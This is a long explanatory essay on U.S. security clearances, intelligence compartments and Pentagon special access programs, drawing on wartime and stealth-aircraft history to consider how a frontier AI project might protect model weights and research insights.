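# Special access programs and intelligence compartments as models for secret AI work

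## Clearances, need-to-know and intelligence compartments

The United States government ranks classified information by the harm a leak would do, and it splits the most sensitive information into compartments, which are named bodies of information open only to people on an access list. Even the highest clearance does not by itself put someone on that list. Intelligence agencies use compartments mainly to hide how they collect information. The Pentagon and a few other departments also run special access programs, which are similar to compartments but mostly cover weapons and military operations.

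In recent years, people in government and the AI industry have looked to these arrangements as a model for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models hold secrets that foreign governments would like to have, and some proposals would classify the work entirely. Compartments have a mixed record. They have kept some secrets remarkably well, but they have also slowed projects, kept facts from people who needed them, and failed to stop insiders, meaning people who take or leak material they can legitimately access. Whether an AI project should copy compartments, which parts it should copy, and who should oversee the result depend a good deal on the details of how compartments work.

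### Levels and tests

President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governs classification. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the system, cites the order as the source of the rules. Under the order, an official may mark information Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when there is significant doubt. The order sets no threshold in money or lives between serious and exceptionally grave damage, so two careful officials can mark the same fact differently.

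The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which limits when it can be used to classify a private company's research.

A person must meet three conditions to read a classified document. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need-to-know, which Obama's order defines as an official finding that the person has to see that particular information to perform or help with a lawful government task. A clearance lasts for years, but a need-to-know covers only particular information and can lapse the day the person changes assignments.

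The clearance process rejects very few people. Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon office that hears clearance appeals, put the share of favorable decisions at 98 percent, according to the March 2026 minutes of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee, NISPPAC (2026), where officials and contractors debate security rules. Vetting may also deter people with bad debts or awkward foreign ties from applying, and employers are unlikely to sponsor someone they expect to fail. But nearly everyone who is vetted passes, and several million Americans hold clearances. Clearances alone therefore cannot keep the number of people who know a secret small, and need-to-know has to provide most of the restriction.

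For ordinary classified documents, need-to-know is applied fairly loosely. In practice, whoever holds the document decides whether the person asking for it has a good enough reason, and a cleared colleague with a plausible explanation will often get the benefit of the doubt. Official policy also encourages sharing. The same order directs agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who pass the three tests, and the 9/11 Commission had already criticized the culture of need-to-know in 2004.

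A fictional analyst, Joan Pruitt, works in a Pentagon office that estimates foreign missile production. She holds a Top Secret clearance and has signed her nondisclosure agreement. She asks for a report on a missile plant that she has followed for two years, so her need to know is clear. The custodian sees that the report is marked SECRET//SI, checks her name in a database, and refuses. Her clearance is one level above the report's classification, but "SI" marks a control system for intelligence from intercepted communications, and nobody has admitted her to it.

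### A category, not a fourth level

Pruitt had run into what is formally called sensitive compartmented information, or SCI. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016) correctly distinguishes the three levels of clearance from two categories of classified information, SCI and special access programs, that carry extra restrictions on handling and access. SCI is easily mistaken for a fourth level because job advertisements ask for a "TS/SCI" clearance and journalists write about secrets "above Top Secret". Obama's order forbids any term for a level beyond the existing three unless a statute provides for one. An earlier version of *ICD 710*, the marking directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), likewise kept the markings for compartments separate from the three classification markings.

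The mistake is understandable because vetting for SCI is stricter than for other classified information, so people with SCI access usually hold Top Secret clearances too. But a document's level indicates how bad a leak would be, while its compartment determines who may see it. A Secret document can be in a compartment, as Pruitt's is, and many Top Secret documents are not in any.

The holder of an ordinary document judges each request as it comes, but access to a compartment is decided in advance. A responsible official puts names on a list and has each person briefed and signed before any document changes hands. The custodian who turned Pruitt away therefore did not have to weigh her reasons. This makes a compartment much harder to talk one's way into, but it also requires somebody to foresee who will need the information, which is difficult in research.

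### Two wartime practices

The American practice of compartmentalizing information owes a lot to the Second World War, particularly to two secrets that the Allies guarded in rather different ways.

Brigadier General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held that each worker should know everything the job required and nothing more. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he called this division of knowledge the heart of security, and he also liked that it kept scientists on their own tasks. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the young women who watched dials and turned knobs on uranium-separation machines did not know what the machines were for. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, complained that the rule slowed the science because people could not tell which of their results mattered to others.

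Groves's rule also made the work less safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that workers at Oak Ridge were handling uranium in water solution. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons and so greatly reduces the amount of enriched uranium that can start a chain reaction. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and the Army had to let Feynman explain some of the physics to the plant's staff before they could store the material safely. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had looser rules. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists inside the fence be able to talk to one another, and he held a regular colloquium for them. The laboratory solved its problems quickly, but one of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design to the Soviet Union.

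ULTRA was the British name for intelligence from enemy messages that codebreakers at Bletchley Park had deciphered, many of them enciphered on the German Enigma machine. If anyone who saw ULTRA gave away that the Allies were reading German traffic, the Germans could change their ciphers and the Allies would lose the source. So the British kept lists of the commanders who could see ULTRA and attached small liaison units to their headquarters. An officer from the unit showed the commander each message, then took it back or destroyed it. Commanders were not supposed to act on a decrypt unless the enemy could explain the action some other way, for instance by a reconnaissance plane that the British had sent over for the purpose.

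The Germans never grasped the scale of Britain's codebreaking, and the British public learned of it only in the 1970s. The Soviet Union knew much earlier, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, was a Soviet agent.

Groves divided the work of building the bomb, which hindered the people doing it. The ULTRA lists restricted who could read a finished product, which is much easier because a general can move a division without knowing how the codebreakers work. Modern SCI descends mostly from the handling of decrypts, but an AI laboratory looks more like Los Alamos, since its staff are building something together.

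### From nomination to debriefing

Three ODNI directives contain most of the current rules. ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), known as ICD 703, defines SCI and sets out its holders' obligations. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008), amended in June 2018, covers personnel, and ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), or ICD 705, also since amended, covers facilities. These directives may soon change, since the whole body of policy was under review according to a notice on the archived list of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

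ODNI defines SCI in Directive 703 as classified intelligence "concerning or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes" that needs protection within formal access control systems. Each control system covers information collected in a particular way. SI, for "special intelligence", covers intercepted communications. HCS, the human intelligence control system, covers spies and other human sources. TK, short for TALENT KEYHOLE, covers satellite intelligence, and its name dates from the spy planes and first photographic satellites of the Eisenhower years. A control system can contain narrower compartments with their own access lists, such as GAMMA, which holds especially sensitive intercepts within SI. This division limits the damage from any one leak, since an analyst cleared only for TK could reveal what satellites can see but would have no list of agents to leak.

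Before vetting begins, Pruitt's office has to nominate her and show that her work requires SI. This can be simple for a government employee. It frustrates contractors, because a company can have a vetted employee on the payroll for months while a military department processes the nomination and schedules the briefing. LaToya Coleman, an industry member of the advisory committee, raised the problem at the May 2025 meeting, according to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), and complained at the March 2026 meeting that there had been no progress for more than a year. The Pentagon's Jeff Spinnanger replied that a pilot program in the Department of the Air Force had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work, NISPPAC reports. Spinnanger was promoting the pilot, so the figures deserve some caution. If they are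 roughly right, and if the Air Force kept its vetting standards the same, most of the waiting did not improve security.

Vetting for SCI is stricter than vetting for a clearance. Under Directive 704, the candidate must be a U.S. citizen, stable, trustworthy, discreet and "unquestionably loyal", and the candidate's close family must not be subject to coercion by a foreign power or criminals. Agencies with polygraph programs may require an examination. Investigators continue to evaluate people after they gain access. ODNI treats the decision as discretionary, so even a candidate who meets every requirement has no right to access, although there is an appeals procedure.

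Pruitt's husband is Norwegian, so she needs an exception, which the head of her agency can grant after finding that the risk is manageable. Security officers then record the exception in Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared database of who has access to what. Other agencies must accept a decision that carries no exceptions, but because hers carries one, a new employer may want to review her case again. If Pruitt herself were Norwegian, only the Director of National Intelligence or a designee could grant the exception, based on a letter of compelling need. AI laboratories recruit from all over the world, so that rule alone would either exclude a good part of their research staff or leave the Director's office with a very large number of letters to review.

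Pruitt then attends her read-in, also called indoctrination in the rules. A security officer explains what the compartment covers and how to handle its material, and she signs an SCI nondisclosure agreement on top of the general one. Her duties now extend into her private life, because ODNI requires people with SCI access to report close, continuing or suspicious contact with foreign nationals, though not casual contact, and to report unofficial foreign travel and usually get approval for it beforehand. The custodian's database now shows her as read in to SI, so when she asks again for the report on the missile plant, she gets it.

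Access to SI does not entitle someone to see everything marked SI. Need-to-know still applies inside a control system, so they cannot see an intercept about a trade negotiation unless their work requires it, and GAMMA material requires another approval.

Markings on the page let a custodian apply these rules without reading the contents. A typical line, TOP SECRET//SI/TK//NOFORN, gives the classification level, then the control systems, then any limit on further distribution, in this case a bar on release to foreigners. Obama's order also requires authors to mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level, so that a reader can see, for example, that only the second paragraph is sensitive. Anyone who quotes or summarizes that paragraph must carry its marking forward. The current version of ODNI's *ICD 710* calls for the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive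 controls. Its success depends on thousands of authors, who each have more to fear from marking too little than too much.

Pruitt has to read the report in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) because ODNI prohibits storing, processing, using or discussing SCI anywhere else. This restriction depends on the compartment rather than the classification level. Under a Pentagon building standard available from EverySpec, Secret or Top Secret material does not necessarily need a SCIF. In *Modernizing the Secure Area*, Fisher (2026), who manages security for a Honeywell aerospace business, writes that SCIFs look to the people who work in them mostly like ordinary offices with odd locks, heavy doors and no phones. Builders have to take care over doorways, wiring, air ducts and sprinklers, and Fisher compares the finished room to a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio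 signals. His claim that a proper SCIF is immune to the most sophisticated eavesdropping is probably too strong, and the amount of shielding varies with the assessed risk. The walls protect against outsiders but do very little to stop people with authorized access from memorizing what they read and disclosing it.

Directive 705 lets an agency head waive the construction standards for a SCIF, either to exceed them or to fall short of them. The agency head can delegate this power to a senior official, but never to the one who accredits SCIFs, so the official who approves a room cannot also excuse its faults. Every waiver goes to a central office within 30 days. An AI company could copy this arrangement at almost no cost.

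According to Fisher, the rooms cost several times as much as normal office space, and an industry representative told the advisory committee in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. The requirements are also changing. Fisher reports that a January 2025 memorandum gave all such facilities until the end of 2028 to meet the current ones. But according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the associated demand for compliance plans on May 4, 2026, while it prepares a new version of the standard. Until that version is published, contractors who want to build have to guess what it will require.

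Suppose next that the CIA has an agent inside the missile plant. Pruitt has no access to HCS, so she cannot see the agent's reports, and her estimate will be worse without them. The usual solution is a sanitized summary, which leaves out the most sensitive details so that people outside the compartment can read it. Intelligence officers often write the summary on the report itself, below a line called a tearline, and may distribute only the text beneath it. The full report might describe what an engineer overheard at a meeting on a certain date. Pruitt would read only that the plant will add a second shift in the autumn. For one class of older intelligence, Directive 703 defines sanitizing as removing all references to sources, methods and activities, anything from which a reader could infer them, and the name of the agency that produced the report.

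This is the most useful device in the system for anyone who wants both secrecy and work that gets done, but its drawback is that Pruitt can no longer judge how good the information is. She may count the CIA's sentence as independent confirmation of the intercept she read last week, when the engineer and the person on the intercepted call both got their information from the same boastful director. Senior readers have had the same problem, because the Director of Central Intelligence (1995) limited how much compartmented detail about sources could appear in finished intelligence, even in the National Intelligence Daily and the National Intelligence Estimates.

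When lives are in imminent danger and there is no time for normal channels, generally meaning less than 12 hours, ODNI lets an agency head or designee disclose even SCI to people without clearances. The agency must sanitize what it can, tell as few people as possible, and inform the originator within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency permits. The information stays classified afterwards. An AI company could write a similar rule in advance, in case it discovers a dangerous flaw in a model.

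After four years Pruitt moves to an office that works on shipping and no longer needs SI. At her debriefing, a security officer repeats her obligations, has her sign to acknowledge them, and takes her off the list. She may not take any documents with her, and the agreement she signed still binds her for life. She still remembers what she learned, so the government then relies on her loyalty and her fear of prosecution.

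### What a frontier AI project would protect

Of the things a frontier AI project would want to keep secret, model weights are the simplest to describe. They are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Because the file is large, sits on known machines, and can be used by researchers who don't hold a copy, protecting it is mostly a matter of securing computers and buildings. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump told agencies to protect the most capable models, and the data centers they run on, against foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. Training data is bulky too, although the recipe for choosing and cleaning it may fit on a page. Plans, such as schedules, chip orders and lists of failed approaches, can look harmless one at a time, but under Obama's order officials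 may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something sensitive that the items do not. The hardest things to protect are algorithmic insights, meaning techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Like what Pruitt carried out of the SCIF in her head, an insight can be explained over lunch or taken to a competitor without copying a file. It can also improve every model a thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Compartments exist to protect this kind of knowledge, but the colleagues a laboratory would have to exclude are often the ones who could improve on the insight.

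## Special access programs: how they are set up, run and overseen

A special access program (SAP) restricts information about a weapon or military operation to people on its own access list, much as SCI controls do for an intelligence source, and adds safeguards beyond the normal ones for the information's classification level. Three Department of Defense documents contain the main rules. *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), or Directive 5205.07, names the officials in charge. *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), or Instruction 5205.11, covers the stages of a program from proposal to closure. *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) covers security for personnel, facilities and documents. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, approved the first two in September 2024 as part of a reform she had issued guidance on the year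 before.

### When a secret qualifies

Under Obama's order, only six officials and their principal deputies may create a SAP: the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general, and the heads of the Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments. They must keep the number of SAPs to an absolute minimum. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that specific information faces an exceptional threat or is exceptionally vulnerable, and that the ordinary safeguards for its classification level would not be enough. The Department of Defense repeats these conditions in its Directive.

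Neither "exceptional" nor "exceptionally grave" has a fixed threshold. The people who argue for SAP status often run the program, and they can have motives besides security, since fewer outsiders ask about a SAP's budget and schedule. The requirement to name specific information probably restrains them more than the word "exceptional" does. An agency could not satisfy the test for everything it knows about training large AI models, but it might for one particular technique, if the government owned or controlled that information.

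### Types, degrees of secrecy and tiers

The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a nonprofit that has long tracked government secrecy, sorted Pentagon SAPs into three types. Acquisition SAPs protect the development and purchase of weapons, intelligence SAPs protect sensitive ways of collecting information, and operations and support SAPs protect military plans and activities. The 2024 documents no longer define these types, and "type" now refers to whether the Pentagon admits a program exists. The old division still helps explain who is in charge, because separate under secretaries oversee acquisition, research, intelligence and policy. It also affects which programs Congress's intelligence committees can see, since they have access only to SAPs that the secretary or deputy secretary has designated as intelligence or intelligence-related.

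Special access programs (SAPs) have three degrees of secrecy. The Pentagon admits that an acknowledged SAP exists but keeps its technology and other details classified. The existence of an unacknowledged SAP is secret, and people on the access list may not confirm it to anyone else. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress. Each added degree of secrecy makes ordinary business harder. For example, a company working on an acknowledged SAP can usually receive its contract's security form through a normal government system, but the form for an unacknowledged one may be classified.

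SAPs also nest inside one another. An umbrella groups related information and contains compartments, which in turn contain sub-compartments. The Department of Defense counts each of these as a SAP, so the number of SAPs is a poor guide to the number of weapons they protect. Some exist only to organize the others, and the rest hold the secrets. Anyone given access to one tier also gets access to whatever is below it, unless the director of the Pentagon's SAP central office makes an exception. Under the previous rules, the smallest nested unit was called a "project", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The term now means a proposal awaiting a decision.

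### From proposal to approval

Suppose an Air Force laboratory finds a way to make a cheap drone look like a bomber on radar. The method would lose most of its value if an adversary discovered how it worked, because the adversary's radar operators could then learn to ignore the decoys. The laboratory tells the Air Force's SAP office, which asks the Pentagon's central office to open a project. The central office gives the project a number and places it under a temporary umbrella, the Transitional Repository.

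The Air Force now has 45 days to submit a plan. The Department of Defense asks it to describe the secret plainly, explain why ordinary safeguards would fail, and propose whether to acknowledge the program. The Air Force must also suggest which existing umbrella the program should go under, recommend whether to share it with foreign governments, and state the criteria for eventually ending its SAP protection. If the plan would create a new SAP, the Pentagon's general counsel reviews it for legality. Asking for the closing criteria this early is sensible, because people find it harder to say when a secret will stop mattering once they have spent years protecting it.

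Next, the plan goes to the SAP Senior Working Group, whose voting members include the central office, the military departments, the Joint Staff and several senior civilian offices. The group can support adding the decoy to an existing SAP, support creating a new one for it, or find that it does not qualify. The central office's director can approve an addition to an existing SAP if the group agrees. The deputy secretary must approve any new umbrella and any protection for something truly novel. The group refers disagreements to more senior committees, and the recommendation that reaches the deputy secretary must include dissenting members' views.

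If nobody decides on a provisional SAP within 210 days, it automatically goes to termination unless someone with the authority grants a waiver. This stops a sponsor from prolonging the SAP by delaying the decision. An AI company whose managers can restrict a project on their own authority could adopt the same rule, so that the restriction lapses unless someone outside the project confirms it.

In this example, the group finds that an existing compartment covers radar decoys, so it puts the drone there. The Department of Defense expects this to be the usual result and says new umbrellas and compartments will be rare.

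### People, rooms and paper

The program now needs Ruth Hanley, an antenna engineer at a contractor. Someone who already has access must nominate her and explain why the program needs her. She fills in a questionnaire about foreign ties and other possible risks, and a vetting official checks her answers and her clearance. This official can send her case for further review but cannot reject her. The government's program manager then confirms her need-to-know, a security officer makes a recommendation, and a separate access approval authority decides. If the authority finds that she does not need the information, she cannot appeal, but her nominator can nominate her again with a better justification.

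Hanley needs only a Secret clearance if the program's information is no higher than Secret. As with SCI, she signs an agreement and attends a briefing, and the Department of Defense requires her to sign before the briefing. The department can also order random polygraph examinations. It treats her as an American even if she holds a second citizenship. Someone without U.S. citizenship needs high-level approval and a nomination from a foreign government that has security agreements with the United States. An immigrant researcher at an AI company would rarely have such a nomination.

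Some SAPs also cap the number of people with access by assigning it to a fixed set of jobs, called billets, and a newcomer must fill one of them. Security staff and system administrators count toward the cap, so a program cannot leave them out of its reported size. AI companies could easily copy this rule. If a member goes on another assignment for more than 180 days and does not need the information there, security officers debrief them and remove them from the access list.

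SAP facilities follow the same construction standards as SCIFs. If two programs share a facility and some people have access to only one, each program needs a separate area where people without access cannot see or hear its work. Visitors without access need an escort, and some facilities use rotating lights to warn everyone that a visitor is present. People may use temporary work areas for at most 40 hours a month and may not store anything in them.

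For each Top Secret SAP item on paper, the manual requires the SAP office to keep a list of everyone who has had access to it. Once a year, the custodian and someone from outside the custodian's chain of command check every accountable item, including details such as its date and page count. The manual also requires two people to carry a Top Secret item between buildings or to destroy one.

These rules are much weaker for computer files. The Department of Defense does not require staff to enter an electronic file in the accountability system while it stays on an approved computer system, or to issue receipts when they send it electronically. It relies instead on access controls, screens where users accept their obligations, and the suspension of accounts unused for three months. Separate cybersecurity rules add protection. But an AI project keeps almost everything as files, so the page counts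 and double couriers would apply to very little of its material.

Inspectors visit at least every two years. If they rate any core area unsatisfactory, work in that area stops until the staff fix the problem, unless the responsible SAP office lets it continue. The threat of a shutdown gives managers a strong reason to take security seriously, but also a reason to hide problems.

Anyone reporting fraud in a SAP must use a special channel, because the staff of the normal hotlines lack access to the program. The Department of Defense lets people report without telling their managers. But the security director of the military department or office concerned chooses the channel, so employees may doubt that it is independent. The Air Force seems to have a better arrangement. It made its inspector general responsible for setting up these channels, according to its *Special Access Programs* (2017).

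As a contractor, Hanley's employer also needs written permission from the government to use the decoy secret in its own research. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the material unless the government lets it keep some. These rules can work for a company that builds a distinct weapon, but they would be very awkward for an AI company, because a training technique learned on one project tends to spread into every later model.

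### Into use, then out of the system

Commanders cannot plan to use a secret weapon they have never heard of, so the Department of Defense discloses capabilities to field commands in two steps. In the first, "inclusion", military planners learn about a capability but get no authority to use it. This should happen as soon as the capability is expected to have an operational effect within 36 months. The second, "apportionment", lets commanders put the capability into their plans and settles who can approve its use. The Air Force would have to nominate the decoy for apportionment no later than 18 months before it is due to enter service or as soon as tests show that it works, whichever comes first. It could ask for a waiver, but it would then have to propose another way for commanders to plan with the decoy.

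Each year, senior officials review every SAP to decide whether it still needs the protection, whether it could go to field commands or allies, and whether a waived program should stay waived. Under the 2017 policy, the U.S. Air Force also had reviewers of selected programs discuss past security incidents, improvements in foreign technology, the consequences of ending SAP status and the cost of the protection. Reviewers should ask about the cost every time, because a leak directly affects the program manager, while the burden of secrecy falls partly on people who never learn that the program exists.

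After some years the decoy becomes common knowledge, or a better one replaces it. The Air Force then proposes to end the old decoy's protection and writes a closing plan that covers contracts, classified material, computers and the effects on other programs. The Department of Defense calls one option termination, in which the information moves to ordinary classification or to another SAP, unless there is nothing left to protect. The other is archiving, in which the information keeps its old protection and only a few SAP offices retain access, which they can grant to others. The archived record of a failure could save a later team from repeating it, but only if someone in one of those offices notices the connection. The compartment that held the decoy normally stays open for other secrets.

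### Who can see across programs

If everyone inside a SAP knows only that SAP, two services can pay for the same invention without finding out. The Department of Defense therefore gives some people access across many programs. It assigns each SAP to one of five oversight authorities: the under secretaries for research, acquisition, policy and intelligence, and the director of the central office. They must ensure that programs stay within their approved scope and do not duplicate each other. Oversight is weakest when these officials also manage SAPs of their own, as some do. They must then coordinate with the other oversight authorities, which helps but is far from independent review.

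Above them is the SAP Oversight Committee, chaired by the deputy secretary of defense. Its members include the under secretaries, the general counsel, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior leaders of the military services. They have the rank to settle a dispute between the Navy and the Air Force, but very little time to study individual programs. The central office, whose director reports directly to the deputy secretary, does most of the detailed work.

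The central office keeps a single register of everyone with access to a Pentagon SAP and of every approved facility. When one program suspends somebody, the director tells the other SAP offices, so the person cannot keep working in another program unnoticed. AI companies should find this easy to copy, since they already keep employee directories and access logs. The register needs strong protection, because a spy who obtained it would know whom to recruit.

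A small group of officials can see every Pentagon SAP. Access goes with their jobs, and the deputy secretary must approve the list of jobs each year. Other people get access to portfolios, which are bundles of SAPs on one subject. People in both groups are cross-briefed, so they are the most likely to notice duplication, but each could also do far more damage than an ordinary program member. To reduce this risk, the Department of Defense has a process that lets auditors, polygraph examiners and other specialists work without a detailed briefing on each program.

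The Pentagon's director of cost assessment and program evaluation advises the secretary on the likely cost of SAP-protected capabilities and sits on the Oversight Committee. The director of operational test and evaluation identifies which acquisition SAPs need outside oversight of their testing. Independent reviewers like these matter more in a secret program than in a public one, where journalists, rival companies and most of Congress can also challenge an optimistic estimate. But reviewers can challenge an estimate only if program staff give them the real numbers. The A-12 aircraft program, covered in the next section, shows how expensive it can be when staff don't.

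All these committees take time. In 2017, the U.S. Air Force exempted its Rapid Capabilities Office, which develops weapons quickly, from its normal SAP committees. A board of four officials supervised the office instead: the secretary of the Air Force, the service's chief of staff, its acquisition head and the Pentagon's acquisition under secretary. The office still had a tailored annual review. Four people can meet and decide in a week, so this arrangement may suit fast-moving AI research better than the full system. Much depends, however, on whether those four are willing to hear bad news.

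### What Congress learns

Because Congress funds SAPs, it requires the secretary of defense to report on them by March 1 each year. Under Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, the report goes to the two Armed Services committees and the defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations committees. It gives the total budget request for SAPs and, for each program in the budget, a short description, the main milestones and the cost in past years. It also includes estimates of each program's total cost and of its cost for the current year, the budget year and the following four years, according to PolicyRisk's *Special Access Programs*, an online summary of the statute.

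For a new SAP, the secretary must also justify its status, estimate its total cost and identify similar programs or technologies. The statute bars the Department of Defense from starting a SAP until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed. The department specifies the 30-day wait only for a new umbrella. When a new secret, like the decoy, goes under an existing umbrella, the department requires officials to notify the committees of the change but doesn't mention a wait. Because new umbrellas are supposed to be rare, committee members may learn of a significant program as one change among many.

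Members of the defense committees can have access to every SAP in their committee's jurisdiction except the waived ones. They have little help in understanding these programs, because only one professional staff member from each party on each committee may have access to all the non-waived programs, and members' personal staff may have no access at all. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, can get access for specific projects. Contractors need the central office's approval before they give SAP material to Congress. But under another statute, secrecy agreements for contractors on intelligence work may not bar disclosures to Congress, which limits the Pentagon's control over what they tell lawmakers.

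Far fewer people in Congress learn about a waived SAP. The secretary can decide, case by case, to leave information out of the report if including it would harm national security, but must then give that information and the reason for the waiver to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists puts this at eight members. The Department of Defense also gives access to the staff director and one security manager of each committee and, for a waived intelligence SAP, to the leaders of the intelligence committees. The secretary or deputy secretary can approve access for others.

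So even a waived program has some oversight from outside the executive branch. The eight members can ask questions and threaten its funding, but they cannot freely discuss it with their colleagues, call an outside expert or hold a public hearing. If they are too busy or incurious to scrutinize the program, nobody else in Congress can do it for them.

Congress has closed some ways around these rules. According to PolicyRisk, Pentagon offices can set up lighter access lists, called alternative compensatory control measures, without creating a SAP, but the Pentagon now has to report on those annually too. The law that requires those reports also bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off access that the defense committees had when the fiscal 2022 defense authorization act became law.

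The U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs* requires annual SAP reports from some other departments and agencies. Parts of the government that none of these reporting laws cover must notify congressional leaders and wait 30 days before starting a program. The U.S. Code also bars them from spending money on the program until their head has briefed those leaders.

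### Old complaints and recent reforms

SAPs multiplied during the military buildup of the 1980s, and so did complaints about them. The GAO reported in 1988 that the Pentagon needed better criteria and procedures for creating them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the House Armed Services Committee concluded in 1991 that the system "is now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support". The Federation links this criticism to expensive failures in which secrecy seemed to encourage bad management.

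The Joint Security Commission, which the secretary of defense and the Director of Central Intelligence had set up, was more concerned with duplication. *Redefining Security* (1994), its report, described how different programs could impose different requirements on the same company. A contractor with several SAPs might have to vet the same engineer more than once, or satisfy two sets of inspectors in one building. The commission wanted common standards and a much simpler classification system, with one level and two degrees of protection. The government has moved slowly toward common standards but still has three classification levels.

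By 2013 the criticism had died down. The Federation of American Scientists thought that SAP management had become more standardized and less freewheeling, but that outsiders could not tell whether the programs had become more successful. Military officers, however, increasingly complained that SAPs kept new capabilities from the commanders and allies who would have to use them.

Hicks's reform dealt mainly with that problem. It gave the central office more control over how SAPs are structured. In 2017 the Air Force's SAP office could create compartments and sub-compartments, but now only the central office's director or the deputy secretary can. Several services can put similar secrets into one SAP, which should make duplication easier to spot. The reform also divided SAPs into two groups according to how widely the Pentagon wants to share them. Joint Force Integration SAPs are for capabilities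 that many parts of the military need, so their managers can delegate access decisions to lower levels and can grant access to people because they might help related programs. Strategic Enabler SAPs protect more sensitive secrets, and their managers are not allowed to do either.

The Department of Defense now lets managers consider "potential to facilitate collaboration and innovation" for one group of SAPs and forbids it for the other. This is the most interesting part of the reform for AI research, where a strict need-to-know rule can exclude colleagues who might improve on an insight. An AI company could divide its insights in the same way, but it would need someone with the authority to resist teams that want their own work in the stricter group.

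The 2025 manual includes measures to reduce the duplicated rules, and it addresses much the same problems that the commission reported thirty years earlier. Department of Defense components may not add their own requirements to a nomination package without an exception. Someone who already has access to one Joint Force Integration SAP can usually join another of similar sensitivity without another dispute over eligibility. SAP offices can allow discussions in existing SCIFs, and organizations that share a facility must accept the results of joint inspections. If a main contractor imposes extra security demands on a subcontractor, the government's security officer must report it.

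Officers had complained for years that space programs were too secret to use. In January 2024 John Plumb, then the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, announced that Hicks had approved a new classification policy for these programs. It would let the services move some of their work out of SAPs and into ordinary Top Secret channels, where many more people could use it in planning.

The reform left some needless complexity in place. The marking "Handle Via Special Access Channels Only" restricts material to people who have access to at least one SAP, even though the material is not SAP information and may not even be classified. The Department of Defense admits in its manual that the marking impedes collaboration, but it has kept the marking and added several ways around it.

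Wider sharing also carries risks. Grouping more secrets under one umbrella lets a person admitted near the top take more of them, and letting lower-level managers approve access makes mistakes more likely. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has struck the right balance, partly because it protects information about how many SAPs exist and how many people are in them.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defense companies generally, will also give up that role for SAP work by the end of July 2029. The Department of Defense has told the departments and offices that manage SAPs to choose another security office to take over. The new inspectors may know the programs better, but the organizations that manage the programs will be choosing who inspects their own contractors.

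## Building technology in secret: the F-117, the A-12 and Timber Wind

Acquisition programs make up 75 to 80 percent of the Pentagon's special access programs, according to a government training course cited in The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon’s Ecosystem Of Secrecy*. The Pentagon therefore has decades of experience doing research and development this way. Most of that work remains secret, but three programs from the 1970s and 1980s are unusually well documented. The F-117 stealth aircraft was a success, the Navy canceled the A-12 attack aircraft before it flew, and the Timber Wind nuclear rocket probably should not have been a special access program at all.

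### The F-117

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked aircraft companies for designs that radar could barely detect. Lockheed gave the problem to its Skunk Works, a small division in Burbank, California, that built advanced aircraft. Denys Overholser, a mathematician there, found part of the answer in a paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that showed how to calculate how edges scatter radio waves. Ufimtsev had published it openly in 1962, and the U.S. Air Force had translated it. Overholser used it in a computer program that predicted how strongly a shape made of flat panels would reflect radar. Because the theory was already public, the United States had to protect the discovery that it could be used to design stealth aircraft.

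The first studies that led to the F-117 were only lightly classified. The government tightened secrecy after Lockheed's design beat Northrop's in radar tests in 1976. Lockheed then built two small demonstrators under the name Have Blue, and the first flew in December 1977. Both crashed, but they showed that the shape worked, and in November 1978 the Air Force ordered a full-size aircraft. The F-117 first flew in June 1981 and was ready for combat in October 1983. Lockheed built 64, five for development and 59 for service. The Pentagon admitted that the aircraft existed on November 10, 1988.

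By then many people had guessed that the aircraft existed. Newspapers had reported on a stealth fighter for years, and in 1986 a model company sold a plastic kit of one, which it called the F-19. But the kit had smooth curves, while the real aircraft was all flat panels. Secrecy had failed to hide the program's existence but had protected the design, which mattered much more.

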